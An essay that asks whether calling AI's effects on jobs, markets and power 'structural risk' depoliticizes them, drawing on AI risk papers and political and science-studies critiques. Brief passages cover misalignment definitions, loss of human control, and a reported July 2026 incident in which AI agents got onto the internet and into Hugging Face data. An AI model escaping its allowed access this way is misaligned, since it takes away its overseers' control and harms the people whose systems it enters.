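# Does calling AI's effects on power and the economy "structural risk" depoliticize them?

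## What "structural risk" from AI means

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use "structural risk" for harm that comes from the incentives and environment in which people act, and that would not fall much if one actor behaved differently. Their usual examples are races between developers, job loss and concentrated power. Critics say the label depoliticizes these issues by moving them out of public dispute, either by shifting who decides them or by making them seem inevitable. Defenders say it does the opposite, because it directs attention past the last person in the causal chain to those who set the incentives.

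### Misuse, accidents and the last step in the chain

The term began as a criticism of how analysts mostly sorted AI's dangers by the late 2010s, into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the possibility that people will use AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, as when a propagandist fakes a video of a politician or an attacker loads explosives onto a drone that finds its own target. Accident risk is the possibility that an AI system will behave in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. People propose to reduce misuse by keeping dangerous tools and findings away from bad actors, and to reduce accidents by having engineers build systems that humans can inspect and that cope with unfamiliar conditions.

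The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that treating AI risks as either misuse or accidents focuses attention on the last step before the harm, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethics guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous devices and punishment for culprits. The causal chain is often much longer, and its earlier links offer more places to intervene.

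Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the railways of 1914. On one prominent account of the First World War, Europe's railway schedules interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. The railways would then have contributed to the war without being misused or malfunctioning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the example only has to show that a technology could do great harm while working exactly as its designers intended.

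Social scientists call the environment and incentives around a decision "structure", and contrast it with "agency", what particular people choose to do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the danger would drop sharply if one agent behaved differently, for example if a malicious user lost access or an engineer took more care. If it would, it makes sense to concentrate on that agent. If the danger would stay about the same, it is better to ask what pressures people to act as they do. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. The comparison also shows what worries the critics, because nobody decides how steep a mountain is, whereas legislatures, company boards and ministries decide many of the incentives that AI developers face.

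### Two directions of influence

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe influence in both directions between AI and the structure around it. AI can change the structure so that even competent, well-meaning leaders come under pressure to make risky choices. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to strike back. If AI makes missiles and submarines easier to find, a state that fears for its arsenal may escalate early in a crisis, and a nuclear war could follow without any AI system taking part in the fighting.

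They put economic harms under the same heading. Markets may become monopolistic if AI brings increasing returns to scale and so favours big companies. Workers may lose their jobs if AI makes it more attractive to substitute capital for labour. The article explains each harm in a short parenthesis that gives an economic mechanism but doesn't mention anyone making a decision.

Structure also influences AI, as in a crash on March 18, 2018, when a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, drawing on later investigations, wrote that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its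 competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Career and market pressures thus contributed to what looked like a technical accident, so better engineering alone would not have been enough to prevent it.

Federal investigators complicated that account. Their preliminary findings were that the sensors observed Herzberg about six seconds before impact and that automatic braking was off, according to Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018). Fuller findings came out in November 2019, nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe published, and showed that the vision system did fail after all. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not identify her as a pedestrian, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving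 fatality* (2019). The braking system was also not designed to avoid an imminent collision, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019).

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the car's human operator failing to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. An attentive operator would probably have had time to react, so on a literal reading of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test this crash was not structural, because changing one person's behaviour would probably have saved Herzberg. But their test concerns the level of risk, not a single event. Uber had put a person alone with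 a mostly self-driving car and supervised her badly, and a different operator might well have become distracted too. The NTSB's chair, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used almost the same phrase, but Sumwalt attributed the chain to a specific organisation.

Within a country, they went on, legislatures, agencies and courts can change such incentives for everyone at once, but no authority can do so between states. They quoted Bob Work, a former US defence official, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage. They concluded that safety is "not just a technical challenge but also a political one", and wanted historians and social scientists to join the engineers. This doesn't seem like an attempt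 to keep the public out. But the politics they had in mind is mostly about coordination, in which rivals recognise a shared danger and all gain by avoiding it, with the Montreal Protocol on ozone as a model. That fits nuclear war better than job loss, where the employer who automates may gain.

### From a perspective to a category

People soon began using the term for different ideas. In response, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argued in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that it names a perspective, not a fixed list of dangers. They say it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent ruin) is structural, because one can look at any risk this way. One can instead ask how much a given risk would fall with better incentives. They still distinguish two loose groups. "AI risks with structural causes" include the Uber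 crash and the misinformation people spread using language models that researchers published to build their reputations. "Non-AI risks partly caused by AI" include nuclear instability and monopoly.

In the comments, a reader objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, since the engineers had presumably known that the car would be less safe and had chosen to look good instead. Clarke largely agreed, and by then had doubts about the whole scheme, which "mostly just introduces unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Clarke wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and that it is unclear what it would mean for a harm to be "mostly" one of them. Another commenter noted that the law has terms between intent and pure accident, including recklessness and negligence. Either term might fit engineers who disable a brake, and both place fault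 with a person.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and compared it to climate change. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied under the post that, to him, "accident" is the word that assigns blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, while "structural" suggests that the structure was at fault. This is one person's sense of the word, but it comes from inside the field and is very close to what the critics say.

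By then structural risk was already becoming one item on lists of AI risks. A legal paper, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe and places structural risks beside accident and misuse among the risks that organisations developing and deploying AI need to manage. This is an odd use of the idea, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe had introduced it for dangers that no single organisation could do much about.

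*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, replaces the structural category with a narrower one, "AI race". Its other categories are malicious use, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It puts mass unemployment under the race, because companies that keep their staff would lose to companies that automate. It puts concentrated power under malicious use, because the concern there is governments and corporations that use AI to entrench themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treated monopoly as a structural matter, whereas the *Overview* holds the powerful responsible. The category an author chooses for a harm can therefore determine whether anyone is blamed for it. Even so, the remedies the paper proposes for the race are far from technical, and include safety regulation, international coordination and public control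 of general-purpose AI.

A later survey, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), changes the name again, listing power concentration and mass unemployment under "systemic risks", a term that has a separate meaning in EU law. It treats the AI race as an "amplifier" of every other danger. It describes responsibility for systemic risks as spread over so many actors that ordinary accountability does not work.

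### Google DeepMind's definition, and Kilian's

The fullest statement from a company is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-wrote. It sets out how a developer might prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most skilled one per cent of adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes (the AI does harm without knowing it) and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented.

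So far, the paper extends the 2019 test to machines. But one of its diagrams adds that in structural risks "no single agent is at fault". That is a claim about blame, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe had made a claim about causes. A danger may persist even if one agent changes course, yet that agent may still have done wrong, as the Uber engineers arguably did. The critics' case is much stronger against the claim about blame than against the claim about causes.

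Shah and colleagues then put structural risks outside the scope of the paper, because each often needs its own approach and because a developer can do less about risks that often call for new norms or institutions. They add that "what should count as a solution may require a broader political discussion". This supports the term's defenders, since engineers at a leading company are declining to decide these questions. But it also leaves a long, detailed plan for safe AGI with about a page on inequality, surveillance and the gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy. The plan gives the company, itself a competitor in the race, no task there beyond improving alignment techniques. Shah and colleagues describe structural harms as slow enough that in principle there is plenty of time to counteract them, although elsewhere in the paper they think it plausible that AI will speed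 up its own development and leave people very little time to react.

Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute goes in the other direction and makes structure the main subject. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, keeps the two directions of influence and adds a third part:

- *Antecedent structural causes* are conditions that exist before the harmful use of AI. Kilian's example is the habit among software developers of publishing their work openly, which can put a powerful model in the hands of people who strip out its safeguards.
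- *Antecedent AI system causes* start with the technology. Kilian's example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media and, by repetition, shift what they want. The evidence here is thin, since Kilian leans a good deal on what is "widely believed" about Brexit and the 2016 US election.
- *Deleterious feedback loops* join the two. Companies hurry releases to stay ahead, states spend more for reasons of national security, and the spending quickens the companies' race. The urgency also ties governments to a few large technology firms.

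Kilian sees trust, power and incentives at work behind all three, at every level from the individual to the world. He admits that sorting cases by what came first is a chicken-and-egg problem, and his scheme is so broad that it excludes few AI risks. His research programme consists of scenario mapping, simulation and foresight exercises, which are work for specialists, so the charge that risk language hands politics to experts applies better to him than to the 2019 article. Even so, he worries at some length that secrecy and speed will let military uses of AI outpace democratic oversight.

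### The same cases as risks and as choices

Much depends on whether a description presents the technology or people as the cause. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the definition of power centralization begins "AI-driven concentration of power and resources", which makes the technology the cause. Critics focus on the people involved. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) criticizes stories of AI catastrophe for recasting social conflicts as technical problems and favouring industry insiders over democratic deliberation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the race as a strategy that can be rejected. It also disputes that the winner would take all, since dangers such as misuse would remain even after engineers had aligned AGI. On jobs, Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* attributes AI's profitability to surveillance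 and the decline of worker power. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* asks whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, with its link to Microsoft's monopoly, is good for society.

Both descriptions of a case can be true at once, because people can be under pressure from incentives that other people made and could change.

| Case | Described as a risk | Described as a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Rivalry pushes firms and states to deploy unsafe AI, though the result is in nobody's interest. | Governments and firms adopt racing as a strategy, and they can drop it. |
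| Job loss | AI makes it more attractive to replace workers with capital, and displacement follows. | Employers decide what to automate, and the decline of worker power makes it pay. |
| Concentration | Returns to scale in AI favour big companies, and markets drift towards monopoly. | Governments allow a few companies to hold power for which they answer to nobody. |

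## The charge from political science: choices presented as conditions

Scholars studying interest rates in Britain and farm projects in Lesotho and Indonesia described how choices come to be treated as conditions people have to live with, long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Some of these scholars study who gets to make a decision, and others study how experts describe a problem. Someone who accuses AI writers of depoliticization could mean either.

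### Decisions at one remove

In a 2001 article on Tony Blair's Labour government, the British political scientist Peter Burnham defined depoliticization as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". The standard example is from May 1997, when the chancellor, Gordon Brown, gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates. The decision stayed political, since a higher rate still leaves borrowers paying more and savers earning more. Ministers also kept much of their control, because they set the inflation target and appointed some of the people who vote on the rate. But voters whose mortgage payments rose could now blame the Bank. Burnham thought this suited Labour, whose earlier governments had left it with a reputation for economic failure.

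Five years later Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller sorted the ways of doing this into three tactics:

- In the *institutional* tactic, politicians set broad goals and hand the decisions to an appointed body, as Brown did with the Bank.
- In the *rule-based* tactic, they commit to a fixed rule, such as an exchange-rate peg or a cap on borrowing, and then present hard decisions as what the rule requires.
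- In the *preference-shaping* tactic, they persuade the public that the state cannot or should not decide at all, for instance because global markets leave no alternative.

Flinders and Buller doubted that "depoliticization" was the right word. They preferred "arena-shifting" because the politics continues in the new arena, where fewer people can see it.

Hay (2007), in *Why We Hate Politics*, orders the places where an issue can sit. He takes politics to be the "capacity for agency and deliberation" wherever people face a real collective choice, according to openDemocracy's *Why We Hate Politics by Colin Hay*. The realm of necessity, where fate settles matters, lies outside politics. An issue can rise from there into the private sphere, then into public debate and finally into government. Cholera, for example, was a matter of fate until people learned that clean water prevents it. It could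 then become a concern for each household, later for newspapers and campaigners, and eventually for a parliament that paid for sewers. An issue moves back down, or is depoliticized, when a government hands it to an independent body or leaves it to private individuals, or when people come to believe that nobody can do anything about it.

Hay thought the general movement in the rich democracies over the previous thirty years had been downwards. He partly blamed talk of globalization, which made governments look too weak to be worth voting for. In his view, the belief that governments are weak can have this effect even if it is false, because people's ideas about politics help to produce the politics they get.

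### Poverty as a technical problem

The anthropologist James Ferguson found something similar in development aid to Lesotho, a country surrounded by South Africa, but there it happened in the description of the problem, before anyone handed over a decision (*The anti-politics machine*, 1994). In 1975 the World Bank had described Lesotho as "virtually untouched by modern economic development", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*. In fact, many of its men earned their wages in South African mines. One of Ferguson's central points, as Gilman and Ticktin put it to him in *Humanity interview with James Ferguson, pt. 1*, is that it makes no sense to treat Lesotho's economy as self-contained.

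The World Bank's description was convenient for an aid agency. An agency can supply the roads, seed and training that a country of untouched farmers needs, but not the better terms from South African employers that a country of migrant miners may need. Ferguson told Gilman and Ticktin that he stopped asking why the projects failed and asked what they did. The projects added offices, staff and procedures, so the state's bureaucracy spread even though the state still controlled very little.

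Li (2007), in *The Will to Improve*, found the same habit among experts who came to the highlands of Sulawesi in Indonesia, and called it "rendering technical". Experts draw a boundary around a problem, collect information about what lies inside it and devise techniques to address it. They leave out what Li calls political-economic questions, such as who controls the land and what law and force protect that control. In one case, which Cochrane quotes at length in *Thought Provokers*, the aid organisation CARE gave out free farm supplies so that poor villagers would stop clearing land in a national park. The poorest villagers had no farms, so better-off villagers took the supplies. They used their new resources to buy their poor neighbours' land and to plant more inside the park. The project failed because it had set aside the question of who owned land.

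Li differs from many critics of experts in two ways that matter for AI. She doesn't look for hidden motives and takes experts at their word that they want to improve people's lives, although she knows of cases where a regime did mean to silence people. Indonesia's dictator Suharto, for example, wanted peasants who had demanded land reform to become a "floating mass" that voted as instructed and concentrated on better farming. Li also calls rendering technical "a project, not a secure accomplishment". Villagers may again raise the questions that experts exclude.

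The political theorist Chantal Mouffe holds that conflict is part of politics because some disagreements between groups have no neutral answer, so a society has to choose between the alternatives. She thinks democracy should let opponents fight over these choices under shared rules, and that talk of consensus mostly hides who lost. She and Ernesto Laclau took the idea of antagonism from Marxism but based it on symbolic differences instead of economic interests, according to *Critical Constructivism*, an essay in the journal Logos. On her view, even a competent expert solution to job loss could be a defeat for workers that nobody had to justify in public.

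### Four checks for a text about AI risk

Together these theories suggest four questions to ask of any text about AI risk. A "yes" counts towards the charge of depoliticization.

- Does the deciding agent drop out of the sentence? In the World Bank's account of Lesotho, poverty had no employers in it.
- Does the outcome come across as unavoidable? If it does, the writer has put the issue in Hay's realm of necessity.
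- Does the decision move to a less accountable body? Burnham's case was the Bank of England. The comparison has to be with whoever held the decision before.
- Does the list of remedies shrink? Aid agencies offered seed and training, and land reform was not on offer.

Three of these questions are about wording and one is about institutions. A writer can leave out the agent in one sentence and name it in the next, so it is better to apply the wording questions to whole documents where possible.

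A well-known sentence about the AI race shows why. It comes from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The sentence, quoted in *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025), describes AI labs in "an out-of-control race" to build and release ever stronger "digital minds" that not even their makers can understand or control. It doesn't use the term "structural risk", but a race between developers is the field's usual example of structural risk.

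The letter only partly identifies who made the decisions, because it describes "AI labs" as racing but mentions no executive or investor who chose to race. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues read the sentence as giving AI itself a kind of agency. That seems a little unfair, since the sentence's subject is the labs, and the digital minds are what they make.

"Out-of-control" also makes the race sound unavoidable, but the sentence leads up to the open letter's request to stop, which assumes that people can stop it.

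The letter also does not move the decision somewhere less accountable. It says such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" and calls on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies won't pause, though it leaves the safety protocols to the labs and independent experts. Its remedies include regulators, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research, but it does not address who owns the systems or who profits from them. The letter as a whole mostly escapes the charge of depoliticization that the sentence alone invites.

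In their remark about jobs, Zwetsloot and Dafoe do worse at identifying who acts, because they describe capital replacing labour without mentioning employers. But they don't treat the job losses as unavoidable or propose a new body to decide about them.

### What commentators said about AI in 2023

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues looked for this kind of wording in 31 English-language pieces by prominent tech commentators, written mostly for general readers in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, along with a few older ones that people in the debate kept citing. Thirteen came from "enthusiasts" for AI, ten from "catastrophists" and five from critics of both camps, while three presented several views. The researchers identified recurring themes by close reading, compared the technical claims with AI research, and then asked what kind of politics the wording implied.

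They found that writers in both main camps described AI as something that develops by itself, with people only reacting to it, as when Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate that "government and industry together can manage the risks". In response, the researchers quote the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli, who gives the example of a woman turned down for a job because a sexist AI system rates her CV as inadequate. The woman is under the power of the people who wrote the system's code and the people who decided to use it, not only of the AI. Both camps also wrote as if AI affected "humanity" as a whole, which hides the groups that lose most and makes it harder for them to organise.

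When the commentators wrote about time and the economy, they presented the outcome as unavoidable, describing a single future, good or bad, that was approaching fast. Elon Musk told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in 2023 that "a time will come when there will be no jobs", which leaves voters to decide only how to cope. Catastrophists tended to favour regulation to prevent extinction, and paid less attention to how AI would redistribute work.

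Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that urgency favours whoever can act at once. Debate and elections are slow, so an emergency seems to call for technology companies to decide, perhaps with friendly officials, and with little role for citizens. The researchers conclude that commentators have made AI a political subject in a way that discourages people from taking part in the politics.

This is good evidence of how some influential people wrote in 2023. It is weaker evidence of how common the habit is, because the researchers chose the texts by judgement and don't report how many show each theme. They admit that the camps are artificial and that short pieces for general readers leave out nuance. They also didn't study readers, so the conclusion that this wording limits participation is an inference from the texts.

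The technical part of the critique is out of date. To show that the commentators oversold the speed of AI progress, Garibay-Petersen and colleagues relied largely on tests of GPT-4, such as its drop in performance on programming problems published after its training. AI systems have since gone far beyond those results, and much of the fast progress that the researchers doubted has arrived. This weakens their complaint that the commentators invented a certainty. The argument about democracy doesn't depend on the technical part, because a real emergency also cuts debate short and gives power to those who are ready to act. Critics have also appealed to urgency, as when one group answered the pause letter by agreeing that it was "indeed time to act", but against the companies' present conduct.

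### Social conflicts recast as engineering

Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix make a stronger charge in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (November 2026). They compare the fear of AI to a "moral panic", the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for public alarm out of proportion to the harm. In a moral panic, newspapers and officials usually exaggerate the threat from a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the alarm about AI instead comes mainly from the executives, scientists and investors behind the leading AI companies, and that it works as advertising, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful.

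They argue that this alarm pushes aside the conflicts the industry causes now, over electricity, water, working conditions, surveillance and the use of other people's data. They call the mechanism "symptomatic reductionism", in which people treat only the most visible symptom of a problem that institutions produced. A dispute over who owns data or who gets the profits then becomes a question of better system design and safety procedures. Decisions about infrastructure, energy and labour become "matters of engineering rather than collective democratic choice". Depending on how lawmakers design them, the remaining remedies, such as licences, thresholds based on computing power and costly compliance procedures, may also favour the biggest companies, because small competitors find them harder to afford.

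Their clearest example of a description that leaves out who is responsible is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI had built got onto the internet and into data on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Luccioni and LaCroix object that the incident came to look like the unpredictable behaviour of "rogue" agents. In ordinary language it was a security failure by a company, and the law already has rules for those.

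*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* argues from examples, but two of the facts it reports weaken its case. Its introduction notes that some of the field's most revered researchers have warned of existential risk, and that thousands of researchers and policymakers have signed open letters to slow AI down. These warnings and letters are hard to dismiss as company advertising, and here Li's habit of taking experts at their word seems the better guide. Luccioni and LaCroix also report that opposition to data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues in the 2026 US midterm elections. New York, Thailand and several cities have temporarily halted construction, so if talk of catastrophe was meant to take energy decisions out of politics, it failed in those places.

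Li's account of experts and later research on governments both give reason to expect this. In *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, Wamsley (2024) describes how the populist left and the nationalist right have gained support by turning policies that governments had left to experts back into political issues.

### Who objects to the term itself

None of the critics above writes about "structural risk". Burnham, Hay, Ferguson and Li published before Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea. Luccioni and LaCroix, like Garibay-Petersen and colleagues, discuss AI talk in general, and much of what they criticize is talk of superintelligence and extinction. The same is true of AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, which disputes the claim that AI's present path is inevitable, and of Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, which points out that the people who warn loudest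 about superintelligence are the ones building it. Scholars of science and technology go further and question the word "risk" itself.

The complaints about the term itself came from inside the field and were narrower. Clarke mainly found the scheme confusing. Rohin Shah remarked that the word "structural" puts the fault on the structure. Of these complaints, only Shah's matches a check for depoliticization, because it means that the term leaves out whoever made the decision.

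Applying the general critique to "structural risk" therefore requires a further argument that is not easy to make. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that people treat the visible symptom and ignore the institutions behind it, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe made nearly the same complaint about the focus on the last step before the harm. The critics can object to the term only when a writer points to the institutions but describes them as if no one were responsible for them.

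### When the charge does not hold

The four questions are useful only if the answer is not "yes" for every text. Otherwise the charge could be dismissed on the ground that any named problem can be called depoliticized, since naming a problem means simplifying it, leaving out some of the people involved and suggesting some remedies over others.

Data-centre moratoriums show that framing an issue as a risk doesn't always depoliticize it. Suppose a city council finds that a new data centre would overload the local grid and stops construction for a year. The council is using risk framing, since it describes a possible harm and acts to reduce it. But the public can see who wants to build and who refused, the council treats the harm as avoidable, elected people make the decision, and a ban is one of the possible remedies.

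A structural explanation doesn't always depoliticize. Hay, whose account of depoliticization is the best known, uses the kind of explanation that critics of "structural risk" distrust. He describes companies that damage the environment because none of them can afford to pay for restraint unless its rivals do too. This is a collective action problem, in which each actor's best choice leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would, and the AI race has the same structure. Hay thinks the problem is still political when described this way, because politics exists to solve such problems, here through a regulator with the power to bind every company. A regulator may be less accountable than a parliament, but it is more accountable than the companies that previously made the decision.

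A "yes" doesn't prove the charge either. Plenty of harmless sentences leave out the agent. Voters may want a central bank to set interest rates, and there are arguments for letting experts decide some questions about AI. A list of remedies may shrink because people have debated the others and found them bad. Some outcomes are also unavoidable. Hay's definition requires a genuine choice, so anyone who accuses a writer of hiding one needs evidence from outside the text that the choice existed. The two sides dispute whether AI companies and governments could stop racing, and analyzing a text's wording can't settle that.

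The question of who decides is the easiest to answer from evidence, because laws and contracts record who was given the decision. It also deserves the most weight, because a parliament that has handed a decision to a company or an agency usually needs a new law to get it back, whereas a writer who leaves out who acted can add that in the next paragraph.

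## The charge from science and technology studies: what the word "risk" settles in advance

A city council that halts a data centre because it would overload the grid passes all four checks for depoliticization. Some scholars in science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies produce scientific knowledge and technology, would still object. In their view, a council that asks only about the risk to the grid has already assumed that the city wants the data centre if the grid can handle it, and has left opponents to prove that it can't.

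### What people do with a risk

The political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) made this argument in "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby", a chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor*. The title refers to a folk tale in which a rabbit punches a figure made of tar and gets stuck to it. Winner thought environmentalists got stuck similarly when they adopted the language of risk, which began to replace talk of hazards and of an "environmental crisis" in the 1970s.

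Winner contrasts risks with hazards. People usually try to avoid or remove a hazard. If there is an open pit beside the path children take to school, somebody should fill or fence it without waiting for a study. But people sometimes choose to take risks, as investors and gamblers do. The word "risk" suggests that someone has weighed a possible harm against an expected gain and may accept the harm.

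Critics who agree to discuss a factory's "risks" concede, usually without noticing, that it has benefits to weigh against the harm and that they share in those benefits. The factory also keeps running during the discussion. Industry had introduced chemicals for decades with little thought for the harm they might do, so pollution was normal, and anyone who wanted to change that had to prove their case.

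Winner illustrates how hard it was to prove harm with a study of people living near Love Canal, an abandoned chemical dump in New York State. The study concluded that the chemicals appeared to be responsible for much of the chromosome damage in residents, but urged prudence because there was no proper control group. The researchers had to be scrupulous, even though whoever dumped the chemicals may have been reckless. The arguments then move from proof to cost, and then to comparisons with everyday dangers, as in a Mobil Oil advertisement that listed lawn mowers, bathtubs and stairs to show that risk is part of life.

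Suppose a government worries that one AI company may come to control most of the computing power on which the country's banks, hospitals and ministries depend. A risk assessor would estimate how likely this is, how much damage an outage or a price rise would do, and what safeguards would cost, then weigh all this against the better and cheaper AI that a very large supplier might offer. Winner would ask why the public should treat the company's growth as a bet the public has chosen to make, when much of the gain goes to shareholders. He would probably also want a different word, just as he wanted people to keep calling dirty air "pollution". A government that calls the problem "monopoly" can ask the company to justify its position instead of asking critics to forecast the damage.

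This argument depends heavily on the word "risk." People speak of the risk of a stroke or a flood without expecting to gain anything from it. Drug regulators assess risks, yet manufacturers have to show that a drug is safe before selling it. The 2023 letter asking AI companies to pause referred to risks and still put the burden of proof on developers, by asking them to build more powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. A law can place that burden on either side, whether or not it uses the word "risk."

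Winner's warning about genetic engineering applies better to AI. He accepted that "risk" was the right word for early experiments with recombinant DNA, because nobody knew whether a lethal organism might escape from a laboratory. But he feared that people would keep asking only about escapes when the question had become whether humans should direct their own evolution. He imagined a rule that would quickly approve any new genetic design unless someone showed a substantial, quantifiable risk. "Risk" also suits the loss of control of an AI system, which is uncertain in the way a laboratory escape was. Who owns the system is a different sort of question, but lists of AI risks include both, and it is easy to judge both by the same method.

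### Asbestos, tobacco and climate

Winner thought that talk of danger does not always help industry. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906), about filthy conditions in the Chicago stockyards, led to new laws, while none of his many books attacking capitalism in general had as much effect.

*Technologies of Humility* (Jasanoff, 2003) summarises the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's theory that modern societies produce risks as a normal part of their technological life, and that these risks often cut across class because wealth gives no sure protection. Beck expected a new politics to follow, in which people with little in common except a shared danger would challenge the companies and experts behind it. Jasanoff adds that poorer people are still more vulnerable in many settings.

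The campaigns over asbestos, tobacco and climate support Beck. In each case, campaigners, and later courts and governments, used scientific findings about harm against powerful industries. In a smaller case that Jasanoff reports, Harvard's Six Cities Study, on the health effects of fine particles in the air, gave US regulators a key justification for a strict standard in 1997. The next year Senator Richard Shelby added a clause to a spending bill to make the researchers release their data, which suggests that the finding had some force.

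Asbestos and tobacco fit Winner's word "hazard", though. By the time the campaigns succeeded, many people had fallen ill or died, so the argument was about harm that had already happened. Campaigners mainly wanted people to stop breathing the fibres and the smoke, and did not have to weigh lung disease against the benefits of good insulation. The emphasis on uncertainty came mostly from the manufacturers.

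Climate change is a harder case for Winner. For a long time most of the harm was only forecast, nearly everyone gains something from fossil fuels, and the policy debate is full of costs and probabilities. Estimates of risk nevertheless helped to create a worldwide movement. But risk arguments about uncertainty and expense also helped to delay action for decades, as Winner would have predicted.

Power concentration resembles asbestos even less than climate change does. Epidemiologists have no patients to count, because the harm is losing a say over decisions, not falling ill. It also does not threaten everyone alike, because the people who hold the power benefit from it. Beck's alliance of the endangered would therefore have to form without the most influential people in the country.

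### What the official definition leaves out

The British sociologist Brian Wynne partly agrees with Beck. In *Risk and Environment as Legitimatory Discourses of Technology* (2002), he grants that environmental risk critique has been among the most effective challenges the forces behind new technologies have met. But he argues that it still rests on the assumption that more science will eventually settle the uncertainties, and that it comes late, after companies and funders have chosen what to develop. Making risk regulators more open can even draw attention away from the harder job of making innovation itself publicly accountable.

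Wynne's main example, in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), is nuclear power. From the 1970s, he writes, experts defined its risk as deaths from the radiation that plants release in normal operation. On that measure driving or cycling was more dangerous, so they concluded that frightened citizens had misunderstood the science. Their definition left out illness, long-lived waste, uranium mining, nuclear weapons, threats to civil liberties and the number of plants that might follow the one under assessment. Citizens who raised these matters were often answering a different question from the experts, one that officials dismissed as "unscientific". Wynne does not dispute that the public knew little about radiation, but he denies that this explains the opposition.

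Research on public attitudes to genetically modified crops offers some evidence for this. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2002) reports on 55 focus groups held in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 1998 and 2000. Participants knew little genetics, but their worries mostly did not rest on mistakes about it. They asked why anyone needed the crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, whether regulators could stand up to large companies, and who would answer for unforeseen harm. They wanted institutions to admit what they didn't know, but did not demand zero risk. They judged those institutions mostly by their past conduct, and saw the "mad cow" affair over infected beef as typical of it, one of many examples they brought up.

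Wynne directed this research, so it is not an independent test of his ideas, and focus groups are better for learning how people reason than for measuring how many hold a given view. But the researchers chose groups they expected to differ, and found much the same arguments in all five countries.

Nearly all of those questions apply unchanged to the AI company with most of the country's computing power. If the assessor defines the harm as outages and price rises, the assessment will omit who owns the machines, what they are for, and whether anyone outside the company could have refused to let it grow so large. A conscientious assessor could widen the definition, which would weaken Wynne's objection, but the assessor would still choose what to add.

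### Four questions to ask alongside the forecast

Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, argued in *The Songlines of Risk* (1999) that deeply held cultural values are built into risk assessment. In 2003 she called risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling "technologies of hubris", because they promise more prediction and control than they can deliver. She argues that they encourage overconfidence about what they measure. Citing Winner, she adds that they pre-empt political discussion, because people who can't put their position in the experts' terms have trouble getting a hearing.

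These methods are also hard to correct. Toxicologists refined their tests of single chemicals while people went on being exposed to many at once. After a US-designed plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas in 1984 and killed thousands, the chemical industry improved its accounting and its risk communication. But nobody developed a way to assess what happens when a plant designed in one country is built in another with very different industrial practices.

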